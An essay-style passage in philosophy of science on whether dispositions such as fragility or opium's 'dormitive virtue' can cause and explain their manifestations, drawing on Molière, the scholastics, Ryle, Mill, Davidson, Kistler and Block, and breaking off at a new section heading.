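# Dispositions, Events and the Dormitive Virtue Objection to Explaining by Capacities

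## The opium joke and the terms of the dispute

A disposition is a property that a thing has in virtue of how it would behave in certain conditions. Fragility is the stock example. A fragile glass would break if somebody struck it, and it is fragile even while nobody touches it. Philosophers also call such properties powers, and people often cite them to explain what happens: the glass broke because it was fragile, the soldier ran because he was a coward, the AI model solved the problem because it is good at mathematics. Since the seventeenth century, critics have complained that explaining an effect by a power to produce it only restates the effect. Philosophers call this the dormitive virtue objection, or the dormitive objection for short, after a scene in a French comedy.

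Molière, in *Le Malade imaginaire*, put on stage a hypochondriac named Argan who wants a doctor in the family. The play opened at the Palais-Royal in Paris on 10 February 1673, with Molière himself as Argan. Near the end Argan's brother suggests that he become a doctor himself. Argan protests that he would have to know Latin, the diseases and the remedies. The brother replies that all this comes with the gown and cap, in which any gibberish passes for learning. A troupe of players then stages a mock graduation in a mixture of Latin and French, with eight syringe-bearers, six apothecaries and twenty-two doctors. The first doctor asks the candidate for the "causam et rationem", the cause and the reason, why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers: "Quia est in eo / Virtus dormitiva, / Cujus est natura / Sensus assoupire." Because there is in it, that is, a sleep-inducing virtue, whose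 nature is to put the senses to sleep. The chorus is delighted, and sings that he has answered well and deserves to enter their learned body. (Later writers often give the phrase as *vis dormitiva*, "dormitive force". Molière's word is *virtus*.)

A longer text of the ceremony, in the Project Gutenberg edition of Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (2003), has a second exchange on the same pattern. Another doctor asks for an evident, a priori reason why physicians prescribe rhubarb and senna to purge the two biles. The candidate replies that these plants have a purgative virtue, whose nature is to evacuate the two biles. The repetition makes the fault easier to see, because anyone who knows the effect can produce the answer by turning the verb into an adjective and adding "virtue", without knowing anything about rhubarb. The candidate also prescribes the same treatment for every disease the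 doctors name, whether dropsy, asthma or fever. He orders an enema, then bleeding, then purging, and repeats them all if the illness persists.

Jokes like this were in fashion. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium*, a talk for a Paris seminar in 1998, mentions two by Pascal, about the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attractive virtue" of a hook, and adds that Pascal was far from rejecting causal powers as such. Molière's version lasted longer than the others and came to be used as a rule of method. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) quotes a commentator, P. Janet, who called it an immortal joke that every philosopher and scientist should remember to avoid confusing words with things.

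### What the doctors meant by a virtue

Scholasticism, the university philosophy of the time, descended from Aristotle. Its practitioners explained what bodies do by forms and qualities inside them. *Form, Substance, and Mechanism* (Pasnau 2004) traces how they came to treat a thing's "substantial form", the inner principle that makes it the kind of thing it is, as something close to an internal cause in the modern sense. Their favourite evidence was that hot water, left alone, becomes cold again. William of Ockham in the fourteenth century, and Francisco Suárez about 250 years later, inferred that something in the water must make it cool. The form was supposed to underlie and explain the water's behaviour, and Suárez held that all of a thing's powers are rooted in its form. So a scholastic physician who credited opium with a virtue was making a claim about something inside the drug.

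He was also admitting that he could not perceive what he was talking about. Scholastic authors divided qualities into manifest ones, such as colour and heat, which the senses grasp directly, and occult ones, which they do not. Hutchison explains in *What Happened to Occult Qualities in the Scientific Revolution?* (1982) that "occult" commonly meant just "insensible", and had little of its present association with the supernatural. The German physician Daniel Sennert, writing early in the seventeenth century, gave the example of the lodestone, which people see drawing iron without perceiving the power by which it does so. Purgatives and poisons were other examples. Hutchison adds a modern one, aspirin, which is a white, bitter, silent powder, though none of these qualities has anything to do with its effect on a headache.

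Occult qualities were an embarrassment to this philosophy. In the Aristotelian account of the mind, the intellect works on images that come from the senses, so a cause that produces no such image lies outside science, even if its effects are obvious. Thomas Aquinas accepted that magnets attract and attributed the attraction to an occult virtue that humans cannot explain. Naming the virtue could then end the enquiry, and seventeenth-century critics attacked this. In 1654, nineteen years before Molière's play, the English physician Walter Charleton complained that the schoolmen put their curiosity to sleep with the "infatuating opium of Ignote Qualities" ("ignote" meaning unknown).

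Descartes turned the complaint into an argument. In a letter of January 1642, which Pasnau quotes, he pointed out that the defenders of substantial forms admit that they do not understand them. To say that an action proceeds from such a form is therefore to say that it proceeds from something one does not understand, "which explains nothing". Descartes wanted explanations from a single kind of matter, common to all bodies, whose parts differ only in size, shape, motion and arrangement. This programme, which historians call the mechanical philosophy, is attractive because its list of basic features is short, applies to every body and can be treated mathematically throughout. It also extends what people already know from visible machines. Charleton argued that every pull anyone has watched involves a hook or a line, so invisible pulls presumably involve small hooks and chains.

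Hutchison finds that the mechanical philosophers kept occult qualities in one sense of the word "quality", which is nearly the reverse of the usual story that science threw them out at this point. The word could mean an attribute of a body, such as being magnetic, or a *qualitas*, a real entity behind the attribute that caused it. The mechanical philosophers rejected the entities, for redness as firmly as for magnetism. They kept the attributes and held that all of them are occult in the old sense, since even redness depends on a structure that nobody sees. Descartes boasted that his principles could account for any quality, however occult. Robert Boyle defended drugs with specific curative virtues against physicians who scoffed at them, and cited opium among his examples of how a very small quantity of matter can change a whole body, much as a finger on a trigger discharges a musket. He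 would hardly have denied that opium has a power to make people sleep, but he objected to explanations that stopped there.

The candidate's answer had been worth giving in its original setting. Hutchison observes that crediting a drug with a "soporific virtue" placed the cause of drowsiness in the drug itself, when the alternative was that the drug summoned some supernatural agency. People took that alternative seriously. Aquinas denied that the relics of saints have a curative virtue, because they cure some patients and not others, and concluded that angels perform the cures. By Molière's day the mechanical philosophers no longer saw supernatural agency as the only other option. They thought of a drug's action as a relation between its fine structure and the structure of the human body, so "the power is in the opium" became a manner of speaking. The answer no longer ruled out anything people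 were worried about. Whether it is empty depends, at least partly, on what the person asking already believes.

Hutchison is generalising over several centuries, and concedes that his picture of the Aristotelians does not fit all of them. Some of it also comes from their opponents. But Pasnau, who works from the scholastic texts themselves, is if anything harder on the critics. He argues that nobody refuted substantial forms. Descartes and Locke never learned enough about the doctrine to do so, and it disappeared because philosophers neglected it. The mechanical philosophers also had no explanation of opium to replace it. Hutchison judges that Descartes's attempts to reduce occult qualities to matter in motion ended in "patent fabrication", and an account of how the drug acts on the nervous system came much later. The argument continued after them, with Leibniz soon calling Newton's gravity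 a scholastic occult quality. Two centuries after Molière, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce partly defended the candidate's answer.

### The terms, with a glass

Suppose somebody hits a wine glass with a hammer and it breaks. The glass's fragility is the disposition. The blow is the stimulus, the condition that triggers the disposition, and the breaking is the manifestation, the behaviour that reveals it. The way the glass's molecules are bonded underlies its fragility and, together with the blow, causes it to break. Philosophers call this underlying property the causal basis.

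They usually take the basis to be a categorical property, one that consists in how the thing actually is, with no reference to what it would do. Size and shape are the standard examples. Dispositions can look insubstantial by comparison, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called them "ethereal". Two glasses that never leave the shelf may behave identically yet differ in fragility, because one would have broken more easily if struck. Some philosophers doubt that any property is wholly categorical. They point out that mass and electric charge seem to consist only in what massive and charged things do.

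An event is something that happens at a particular time, such as the blow or the breaking. The glass is an object. It exists rather than occurs, and it has a colour, a weight and an age, which no event has. Its fragility is a lasting property, present since the glass-blower finished it, and is neither an object nor an event.

Dispositions include capacities, which are what a thing can do, and tendencies, which are what it is inclined to do. A glass may have the capacity to hold a quarter of a litre, and a tall glass on a narrow foot has a tendency to tip over. A thing may seldom exercise a capacity, so evidence that it can do something is often poor evidence that it tends to do it.

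Everyday disposition words are vaguer than this vocabulary suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses fragility as an example. Striking presumably triggers it, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking does. The manifestation also varies, since a glass shatters, while a fragile house of cards collapses without a single card breaking. Philosophers therefore distinguish conventional terms such as "fragile", which leave both stimulus and manifestation unstated, from canonical descriptions such as "disposed to break in response to a blow", which state both. "Dormitive" falls in between because it openly names the manifestation but leaves the stimulus unstated (presumably swallowing some unspecified amount). This is probably part of why Molière's joke works so well, since few people laugh at "It broke because it was fragile", which is the same kind of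 answer.

We also have some choice about where to locate a disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis imagines himself and a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or both, or that the pair is disposed to respond to the meeting. Likewise, opium's power to make people sleep goes with a susceptibility in people, which is more or less what the mechanical philosophers meant by the frame of the body.

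### Is a disposition just a "would"?

The empiricist philosophers of the early twentieth century hoped to define words like "soluble" using only observation and elementary logic. A natural first definition is that a thing is soluble if the sentence "if it goes into water, it dissolves" is true of it. In elementary logic, however, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so a copper coin that never gets wet would count as soluble. Rudolf Carnap avoided this by giving the word a meaning only for things that do go into water. He accepted that his rule leaves undetermined whether the sugar still in the bowl is soluble.

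What the sugar in the bowl has going for it is that it *would* dissolve. Conditionals of this sort, about what would happen if something were the case, are called counterfactuals, and they yield the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if it were the case that C.*

Here M is the manifestation and C the stimulus condition. The analysis matters to the dormitive objection because, if it is right, "opium has a dormitive virtue" means only that people would fall asleep if they took opium. The candidate's answer would then nearly repeat the doctor's question, with "would" added.

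But the analysis faces counterexamples of three kinds. The first is the mask, which blocks the manifestation of a disposition that is present, so the conditional is false even though the object has the disposition. For example, a glass wrapped in enough packing material is still fragile, which is why somebody wrapped it, but it would not break if somebody struck it.

A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing. C. B. Martin, who came up with the case, defined a live wire as one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He then imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, it would conduct" is then true, even though the wire is dead when nothing is near it. A reversed electro-fink cuts the power to a live wire whenever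 a conductor touches it, so the conditional is false although the untouched wire is live.

In a case of mimicking, an object behaves as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam lives within earshot, and comes and tears the dish apart on hearing the sound. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it is not fragile.

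Electro-finks and styrofoam-haters are invented examples, but they illustrate something common. People pack fragile things every day to keep them from breaking. A patient who takes opium with a strong stimulant may stay awake, even though the opium still has its power to cause sleep. Sugar has no such power, but a patient who swallows a sugar pill believing it is opium may doze off.

Lewis's repair adds the causal basis. On his analysis, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B (one that does not depend on x's surroundings) such that, if C were the case and x kept B for long enough, C and B would jointly cause x to M. This deals with finks, because the live wire on the reversed device has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them while a conductor touched it.

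Masks and mimics are harder for Lewis. The wrapped glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still does not break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that gives it its distinctive sound, and that structure would help cause its destruction, so the dish wrongly qualifies as fragile. Lewis's answer was to describe the dispositions more exactly. The wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, and fragile things break by a direct and standard process that does not involve an angry neighbour. But he had also assumed that dispositions are intrinsic. An unwrapped duplicate of the glass is disposed to break under a plain blow, so on that assumption the wrapped one must be too. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of strategies for rescuing the analysis from masks and mimics and concluded that some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's amendments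 redundant.

Other philosophers, such as Sungho Choi, prefer to keep the simple analysis and revise the verdicts about the counterexamples. On Choi's view, the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and the conditional for that second disposition is true. This view is consistent, and it treats all the counterexamples alike, which Lewis's repair does not. But it also implies that a glass can lose a disposition because somebody put it in a box, which is hard to accept.

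The existence of this dispute matters more to the question of explanation than its outcome. On the ordinary verdicts, a thing can have a power without showing the effect, or show the effect without having the power. "He fell asleep because of the opium's power" therefore has more content than "he took opium and fell asleep", because it rules out cases like the sugar pill. So the candidate's answer, which was supposed to have no content, has a little.

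### Three questions in one joke

People who laugh at the candidate may think that the power he cites is an illusion, or only that citing it is useless. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* separates these two complaints and notes how easily people slide from the second to the first. It argues that the answer is circular only because the doctor has already granted the power in saying that opium makes people sleep. It does not follow that there is no power. "Because it makes people sleep" is a perfectly good answer to a different question, such as why nobody should take opium before driving.

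The complaint of uselessness needs dividing again, since an answer can fail to explain or merely fail to tell anyone something new. The three questions are then whether the disposition causes its manifestation, whether citing it explains the manifestation, and whether citing it tells anyone something new. The answers can differ. Suppose a visitor finds Tintin, the essay's example, slumped in a chair beside an empty cup, and learns that the cup held a sleeping drug. This is news to the visitor, because Tintin might have been exhausted or been hit on the head. It also explains something, if only by directing the visitor to the contents of the cup and how they act on the nerves. But it leaves open whether the drug's *power* was a cause of his sleep or only its chemistry was. In the examination scene, even if the scholastics were right that the virtue is a real cause in the opium, the examiner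 learned nothing from hearing about it.

The question about causes is also ambiguous. A property is causally relevant to an event if it belongs in a causal explanation of that event. It is causally efficacious if it helps bring the event about, which is a stronger claim. If the wine glass had a green tint, the tint was neither relevant to the breaking nor efficacious in it. The glass's fragility looks relevant, since the same blow would only have made a tougher glass ring. But the hammer landed and the molecular bonds gave way, and it is hard to say what the fragility contributed beyond that. A philosopher can therefore grant that fragility belongs in the explanation and deny that it helped cause the breaking. A simpler reason for denying this, which needs no physics, is that fragility is not an event, as the blow and the breaking are.

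## The argument that only events can be causes

The best-known version of this argument is in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking the idea, which he called the ghost in the machine, that private inner events cause everything people visibly do. He took his main premise, that only events can be causes, from the people he was attacking. If we say that a man boasted because he is vain, they will answer that vanity is a disposition, not an event, and that only an event could have caused the boast. They conclude that a feeling or impulse of vanity must have occurred just before the man spoke.

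Ryle thought this conclusion absurd. A vain man's heart sinks when an eminent person forgets his name, but he has no special pang of vanity. If he had one, he would be the first to know how vain he was, but he is usually the last. Someone who studies symbolic logic out of interest does not feel a twinge of interest before each page, and even if he felt one every twenty minutes, he would still be reading out of interest in between. If motives were private feelings, no one could check another person's motives, but we find them out fairly well by watching what people do. So Ryle kept the premise that only events are causes and gave up the assumption that "because he is vain" names a cause.

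### Politeness and the salt

A man passes his neighbour the salt at 8.15 out of politeness. The cause has to account for his doing it then, so it must be something that happened at about that time. But he was just as polite at 8.14, and has been for thirty years, so his politeness is not the cause. Ryle says that hearing his neighbour ask for the salt, or noticing his neighbour's eye wandering over the table, made him pass it at that moment. Similarly, a glass that breaks at 10 p.m. was brittle all day, and the impact of a stone at 10 p.m. caused it to break.

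This reasoning conflates two complaints about dispositions, that they last too long and that they are not happenings at all. A disposition can avoid the first complaint and still face the second. The electro-fink, the device that makes a dead wire live just as a conductor approaches, could give the wire a disposition that lasts half a second. Such a disposition is as brief as any event and begins at the right moment, but it is still a condition of the wire and not something that happens. Ryle would deny that it is a cause too, since he says of motives that they are "not happenings" and so not "of the right type to be causes".

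He then needs another account of "because", and he holds that the word has two senses. Someone who says that the glass broke because a stone hit it reports an event that caused the breaking, but someone who says that it broke because it was brittle reports no event and instead states a generalisation about this glass, roughly that if something sharply struck or twisted it, it would fly into fragments, and would not dissolve, stretch or evaporate. The explanation consists in the stone's impact fitting the "if" part and the shattering fitting the "then" part. Likewise, "He boasted from vanity" places the boast under the generalisation that whenever this man sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does what he thinks will win them.

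Ryle compares a law of nature to a season ticket, because it lets anyone who knows it infer one fact from another as often as they like. A statement about a disposition similarly lets us make inferences about a single thing or person. If we know that John Doe knows French and that he has read a telegram in French, we can infer that he understood it. On this account, when Molière's candidate says that opium has a dormitive virtue, he only entitles the examiner to an inference the examiner could already make, from someone's taking opium to their falling asleep.

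Ryle thinks that people who take the ticket for a further fact about hidden processes in John Doe or in the glass make the same mistake as someone who takes a rule of chess for an extra, invisible chessman. They want a hidden process to justify the inference from the blow to the breaking, but they only infer that process, so they would need another one to justify *that* inference, and so on. He adds that finding the hidden process would only entitle us to predictions we already make. This last claim is plainly wrong about glass, because people who know how its structure makes it brittle can work out how to make it tougher, which nobody could do with the ticket alone.

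Motives are also a problem for the account. In *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (2015), Alvarez takes up an objection that Elizabeth Anscombe made in the 1950s, that a man may boast from vanity just once, without any generalisation about him being true. Alvarez therefore separates the motive from the trait. Saying that John joined the tennis club out of ambition tells us what he wanted on that occasion, while saying that he joined because he is ambitious adds that he is generally like that. So Ryle was wrong to count motives as dispositions, but his argument still applies to traits such as politeness and cowardice.

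A more damaging objection is that anyone who calls a thing brittle also makes a claim about what it is like inside. Petersson (1999), in *Om begreppet ’disposition’ och dispositionella analyser av önskningar*, a Swedish article on whether desires are dispositions, imagines a devil who is determined to crack a sheet of ice whenever somebody walks on it. We can safely infer a crack from a footstep, so we have Ryle's inference ticket, but we would not call the ice brittle. (Lewis's styrofoam dish is a case of the same kind.) Suppose instead that ordinary ice breaks under one walker and later holds under another of the same weight. If everything else outside the ice is equal, we conclude that something in the ice has changed, assuming chance plays no part. So there is a fact about the ice itself. If Ryle wants to deny that this fact is a cause of the breaking, he has to argue that it lasts too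 long or that it is not an event.

### Standing conditions

John Stuart Mill had answered the complaint about duration a century earlier, in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He held that the real cause of an effect is the whole set of conditions it requires. When a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say that eating it caused his death, but somebody else might have eaten the same dish unharmed. The death also required the man's bodily constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. These other conditions were lasting states, which could have gone on for any length of time without a death, and the effect followed as soon as the eating completed the set. The eating therefore looks more closely connected with the death than the other conditions do, though all were equally indispensable. Similarly, a chairman's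 casting vote settles the matter but contributes no more to the result than any other vote in favour.

Mill also noticed that people who are uneasy about lasting causes tend to invent brief ones. He says that even scientists are reluctant to say that the earth makes a stone fall, because the earth has been there all along. They instead credit a force that the earth exerts, which they can picture as used up with each effort and so as new at every instant. Ryle's opponents similarly put an impulse of vanity between the vain man and his boast. Ryle got rid of the impulse by denying that vanity is a cause, but Mill could do so without that denial, by letting a lasting state be part of the cause.

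But Mill gives little support to the view that powers are causes. When people attribute the stone's fall to a "power or property of the earth", he calls this a roundabout way of saying that the earth causes it. Talk of the earth's attraction adds only that the stone moves towards the earth, which is a feature of the effect. His argument allows the dead man's constitution to count as one of the causes of his death, but it does not follow that the man's *susceptibility to the dish* is also one.

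The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, divides causes differently, into triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before the effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause makes the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, and without them nothing would happen on the screen. Similarly, a drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, but only because an electrician once wired the thermostat to the boiler.

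Dretske's distinction seems to resemble Ryle's two senses of "because", except that Dretske counts both as causal. It also loosens the demand that a cause come shortly before its effect, since the electrician may have come ten years ago. It gives less support to the view that dispositions are causes, because Dretske defines structuring causes as events, such as the electrician's visit or whatever happened in a man's childhood to make him polite. The politeness itself is an effect of those childhood events. (Dretske is not quite consistent here, since his examples of hardware and programming sound like lasting conditions.) A defender of Ryle could accept the distinction and still deny that politeness causes anything.

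Electricity is a harder case for him. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, points out that the voltage across a copper wire and the wire's resistance together determine the current, even when neither of them changes. By Ohm's law the current equals the voltage divided by the resistance:

*I = V / R*

If we apply 10 volts across 5 ohms, the current is 10/5 = 2 amperes. Across 10 ohms, it is 10/10 = 1 ampere. If both circuits run for an hour with nothing changing in either, the first still carries twice the current of the second because its resistance is half as great. Resistance is a fair example of a disposition, since a wire with a resistance of 5 ohms is one in which 10 volts would produce 2 amperes.

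Ryle might reply that a steady current is itself a lasting state, whereas a glass breaking is an event. We can answer him by adding to each circuit a fuse that melts at 1.5 amperes and closing both switches at 10 p.m. The fuse in the 5-ohm circuit melts and the other does not. Closing the switch explains why the fuse melted at ten, but the resistance explains why only one fuse melted, since we closed both switches at the same moment. The current also depends on the resistance in a way that the resistance does not depend on the current, although the equation might suggest otherwise. If we swap the resistor, the current changes, but if we change the current by turning up the voltage, the resistance stays more or less the same.

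Kistler concedes that unchanging properties may be unable to produce a change on their own. This is a small concession, because events cannot do it on their own either. For example, a stone that breaks a window will not break a steel plate when thrown just as hard.

### What causation relates

Ryle's other complaint is that a disposition is the wrong type of thing to be a cause. Examples do less to settle this complaint, because the answer depends on what kinds of things causation relates. Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that people's reasons cause their actions, thought the complaint easy to answer. He wrote that we often name states and dispositions as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, a plane crashed on take-off because the air was abnormally hot, or a plate broke because it had a crack.

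Alvarez finds that Davidson and Ryle were closer than this suggests. Like Ryle, Davidson held that only events are causes in the strict sense. On his view, the defect in the bridge is a causal condition, and anyone who cites it assumes that some event set off the collapse, even if nobody knows which. Ryle thought the neighbour's request was a cause of the man's passing the salt. Both accept that only an event can explain why something happened *when* it did. But Davidson treats the disposition as a condition that belongs in a causal explanation, while Ryle denies that it is a state of the man or the glass at all.

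For Davidson an event is a particular thing, like a chair, that people can describe in many ways. "The blow", "what Anna did at ten" and "the striking of a brittle glass" may all refer to one event, which has the same effects however it is described. Brittleness is mentioned only because somebody has chosen a description that includes it. The blow is the cause, but brittleness can be causally relevant because a good explanation depends on a good description.

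Davidson's view that only events are causes excludes other properties as much as it excludes dispositions. The weight of the hammer, the shape of its head and the way the molecules of the glass hold together are not events, so on this view they are not causes either. Nobody can therefore use the view to show that the molecular structure is a cause and brittleness is not.

Philosophers who favour events also find it hard to leave properties out. As Handfield explains in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, Lewis treated causation as a relation between distinct events. But in Lewis's analysis of dispositions, the cause of the breaking includes the glass's *having* a certain intrinsic property, which it may have had for fifty years. If we stretched the word "event" to cover that, it would presumably cover the glass's being fragile too, and the premise that only events are causes would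 no longer exclude anything Ryle wanted to exclude.

Kistler thinks that Davidson's view is wrong about properties in general. Suppose a red billiard ball hits a stationary white one head-on, in a perfectly elastic collision, and passes on its momentum. One person explains the white ball's momentum by the fact that the red ball had that momentum when it hit, and another by the fact that the ball was red. On Davidson's view, both people have described the same event, so the second has at worst chosen an unhelpful description. Kistler answers that the second explanation is false, and that something in the collision must make it false. He concludes that facts can stand in a causal relation, which he calls causal responsibility. In this case, the fact that the red ball had that momentum before the impact is causally responsible for the fact that the white ball had it afterwards, and the red ball's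 colour plays no part.

A follower of Davidson can reply that there are laws about momentum in collisions and none about colour, so only one of the two descriptions brings the event under a law. But this seems to reverse the order of explanation. Physicists have laws about momentum because momentum makes a difference to what balls do. If we repaint the red ball green, the white one will move off exactly as before, whereas if the red ball arrives at half the speed, the white one will leave at half the speed.

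Helen Steward, in a 1997 book that Kistler discusses, agrees that facts belong in causal explanations but denies that they cause anything. When we attribute a disposition to a thing, we state a fact about it, and she holds that facts are entities determined by language. Mill's example of an army that was surprised because its sentinel was off his post gives her view some support. The sentinel's absence belongs in the explanation, but an absence does not do anything. Mill says we mean only that the army would not have been surprised if the sentinel had been on duty. If some facts explain an event without helping to bring it about, we cannot infer that fragility helped to break the glass merely because it appears in a good explanation of the breaking.

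Kistler's answer depends on an ambiguity in the word "fact". In one sense, the fact that a cup contains water differs from the fact that it contains H₂O, because a person can know one without knowing the other. In another sense, they are the same fact, a single circumstance that we can describe in either way. Facts in the first sense do depend on language, as Steward says. But the red ball's momentum is a circumstance, and it would exist even if nobody had a word for it. Other philosophers call this a property instance, meaning a particular thing's having a particular property. Kistler's answer is convincing for momentum but less clearly so for fragility, because a sceptic can say that the only circumstance in the glass is its molecular bonding, and that "fragile" is a word for what the bonding leads to.

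### A disposition to manifest a disposition

Even if lasting properties can be causes, dispositions might face a separate difficulty. Squires, in *Are Dispositions Causes?* (1968), tried to show that treating them as causes leads to an infinite regress. A fragile glass breaks on some occasions and not on others. If its fragility is a cause of the breaking, something has to explain why the fragility manifests itself when it does. Squires proposed that this would have to be a second disposition, the fragility's disposition to manifest itself. But the second disposition may also fail to manifest itself, so we need a third to explain when it does, and so on.

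The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong took the opposite side in *Dispositions are causes* (1969), and he later compared the regress with a harmless one, as Kistler reports. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and it is true that it is true that it is raining, and so on for ever. Nobody thinks that this takes an infinite amount of weather, because the rain makes every sentence in the series true. In the same way, the glass's fragility makes true whatever we say about its disposition to manifest its disposition to break. (Armstrong also identified fragility with the underlying structure, but this reply works without that.)

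The regress need not get that far. The glass broke when it did because a stone hit it. A second disposition would not help explain the timing, since the glass would have had it all day, like the first. Some things do have dispositions to acquire dispositions. A piece of iron, for example, can become magnetic if somebody strokes it with a magnet, and being magnetic is itself a disposition. But we learn this by testing the iron in a particular way, and it does not follow from the fact that iron has dispositions.

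Ryle's argument survives only as a point about timing. A disposition that has stayed the same cannot by itself explain why something happened now rather than earlier. To explain why the glass broke at ten and not at nine, we have to mention the stone that hit it. But the stone does not explain why this glass broke when an equally hard blow only made the one next to it ring. For that, we have to mention the glass's fragility.

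The point holds only for dispositions that stay the same. A shelf may carry the same books for years while damp weakens the wood, until it gives way without anyone striking it or adding a book. It lost its capacity to bear the load, and losing a capacity is an event. Some dispositions also need no trigger. Kistler mentions radioactive substances, which are disposed to decay although no observable factor triggers the decay. An atom of radium may decay at 10 p.m. without anything having happened to it beforehand. Its instability does not explain why it decayed at that time, but as far as physicists can tell, nothing else does either.

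## The argument that a power is tied to its effect by definition

Even if lasting properties can be causes, powers differ from most of the others in that we define them by their effects. A chemist could describe the weight, colour and composition of a lump of opium without mentioning sleep, but nobody can explain what "dormitive" means without mentioning it. Some philosophers have concluded from this alone that a power cannot cause its manifestation. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, considers this the most important of the general objections to treating dispositions as causes, and finds it in Molière's joke. The argument runs:

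1. It is part of the meaning of "dormitive" that dormitive things make people sleep.
2. Causes and effects are only contingently connected, which means that the cause could have occurred without the effect.
3. Therefore the dormitivity of opium does not cause sleep.

Premise 2 comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can tell what a thing will cause by examining the thing alone. Someone who had never heard of opium could study a lump of it without suspecting that it makes people sleep. But if we told him that the lump was dormitive, he would know that it makes people sleep without doing an experiment. So the link between dormitivity and sleep doesn't seem to be causal.

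In *Can the mind change the world?* (1990), the American philosopher Ned Block gave a version of the argument that does not use premise 2. He was mainly concerned with minds. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, so they define pain, roughly, as the state that injuries produce and that makes people wince. If dormitivity cannot cause sleep because we define it as what brings sleep, then presumably pain cannot cause wincing either.

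Block defines something as dormitive if and only if it has some property that causally guarantees sleep when somebody swallows it. It follows that anyone who takes a dormitive pill will sleep. We therefore already understand why dormitivity and sleep go together, and Block asks why we should suppose that a law of nature connects them as well. He does not think a logical link rules out a causal one, but he thinks we would need some special reason to add the causal link, and he sees none.

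This argument has some force, because one fact can guarantee another by definition without causing it. Richard Rupert gives the example of a widow in *Functionalism, mental causation, and the problem of metaphysically necessary effects* (2006). If a woman is a widow, her husband is dead, but her being a widow did not kill him.

Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, finds Block's request for a special reason puzzling. Unlike the definition of "widow", the definition of "dormitive" mentions causing, so anything that satisfies it must stand in a causal relation to sleep. However, Bradley first shortens Block's definition of dormitivity to "a property that causes sleep" and says that nothing is lost, when in fact this changes which property dormitivity is. On the short definition, dormitivity is the property that causes sleep, so it causes sleep by definition. On Block's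 own definition, a pill is dormitive if it has *some* property that causes sleep, and that property might be its chemical structure. Bradley's reply therefore shows that something about the pill puts people to sleep, which Block never doubted, but not that dormitivity does.

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, replies more modestly that Block may have found one reason why dormitivity is relevant to sleep, but there could be another. Block has shown at most that dormitivity *might* be causally idle. He would need something like premise 2 to show that it is.

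### The cause of the breaking caused the breaking

The usual answer to premise 2 goes back to Davidson. Suppose a stone breaks a window. "The cause of the breaking caused the breaking" is trivially true, provided the breaking had a cause. But the cause of the breaking was the impact of the stone, and "the impact of the stone caused the breaking" is not trivial, since a bird might have broken the window instead. Both sentences are about the same two events. If the triviality of the first showed that the impact did not cause the breaking, nothing would ever cause anything, because we can describe any cause as the cause of its effect.

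Many ordinary words work like this. Sunburn is, by definition, a burn caused by the sun. If a lamp produced exactly the same red patch on someone's skin, it would not strictly be sunburn. So it is true by definition that the sun causes sunburn, but the sun really does burn people. As Bradley says, the logical relation holds between the sentences "there is sunburn" and "there is a sun", while the causal relation holds between the sun and the skin.

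Similarly, "the lethal injection caused a death" is true in any circumstances where we could correctly call the injection lethal. But the substance injected might have been harmless if the laws of nature had been different. So this injection was not necessarily lethal, even though it is necessary that an injection kills if it is lethal.

McKitrick also considers a more exact form of the argument, which starts from a test for whether a property is causally efficacious. A property that helps cause an event should belong to a set of properties that is minimally sufficient for that event. A set is minimally sufficient if, given the laws of nature, it ensures that the event happens and no smaller part of it would. For the breaking of a glass, the set might contain a certain type of molecular bonding and a blow of a certain force.

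The test is too permissive. Suppose a refrigerator has the property of cooling whenever it hums. This property and the humming together ensure that the food stays cold, so the humming passes the test, although it cools nothing. One suggested fix is to require that the laws of nature be needed to derive the effect. The molecular bonding still passes, because we need the laws to derive the breaking from the bonding and the blow. Fragility fails because, by definition, a fragile thing breaks when struck, other things being equal.

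But this requirement excludes too much. We can call whatever property caused the breaking "the property that caused the breaking". If we then say that the glass had the property that caused the breaking, it follows without any laws that there was a breaking. Whether the molecular bonding met the requirement would therefore depend on what we called it, but what a property does cannot depend on what we call it.

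Premise 1 also gives us less knowledge than it may seem to. Bradley illustrates this with a simplified history of dark energy. In 1998 scientists discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Suppose they then introduced the term "dark energy" to mean whatever is causing this. It would be true by definition that *if* dark energy exists, it speeds up the expansion. But nobody could learn from the definition that dark energy exists. Rudolf Carnap proposed dividing scientific theories in general this way, into a claim that something has certain effects, which needs support from observation, and a conditional that fixes what we call it.

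These replies work well for words that pick out a cause by mentioning its effect. "Dark energy", in Bradley's story, names whatever does the causing, and "the lethal injection" refers to an event we could describe in other ways. If "fragility" likewise just names the molecular bonding of the glass, then fragility causes breaking, and that settles the argument. But Block's definition of dormitivity suggests that a power is a different property from the one that underlies it, and that the connection with the effect belongs to the power itself as well as to the word.

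### Jackson's version

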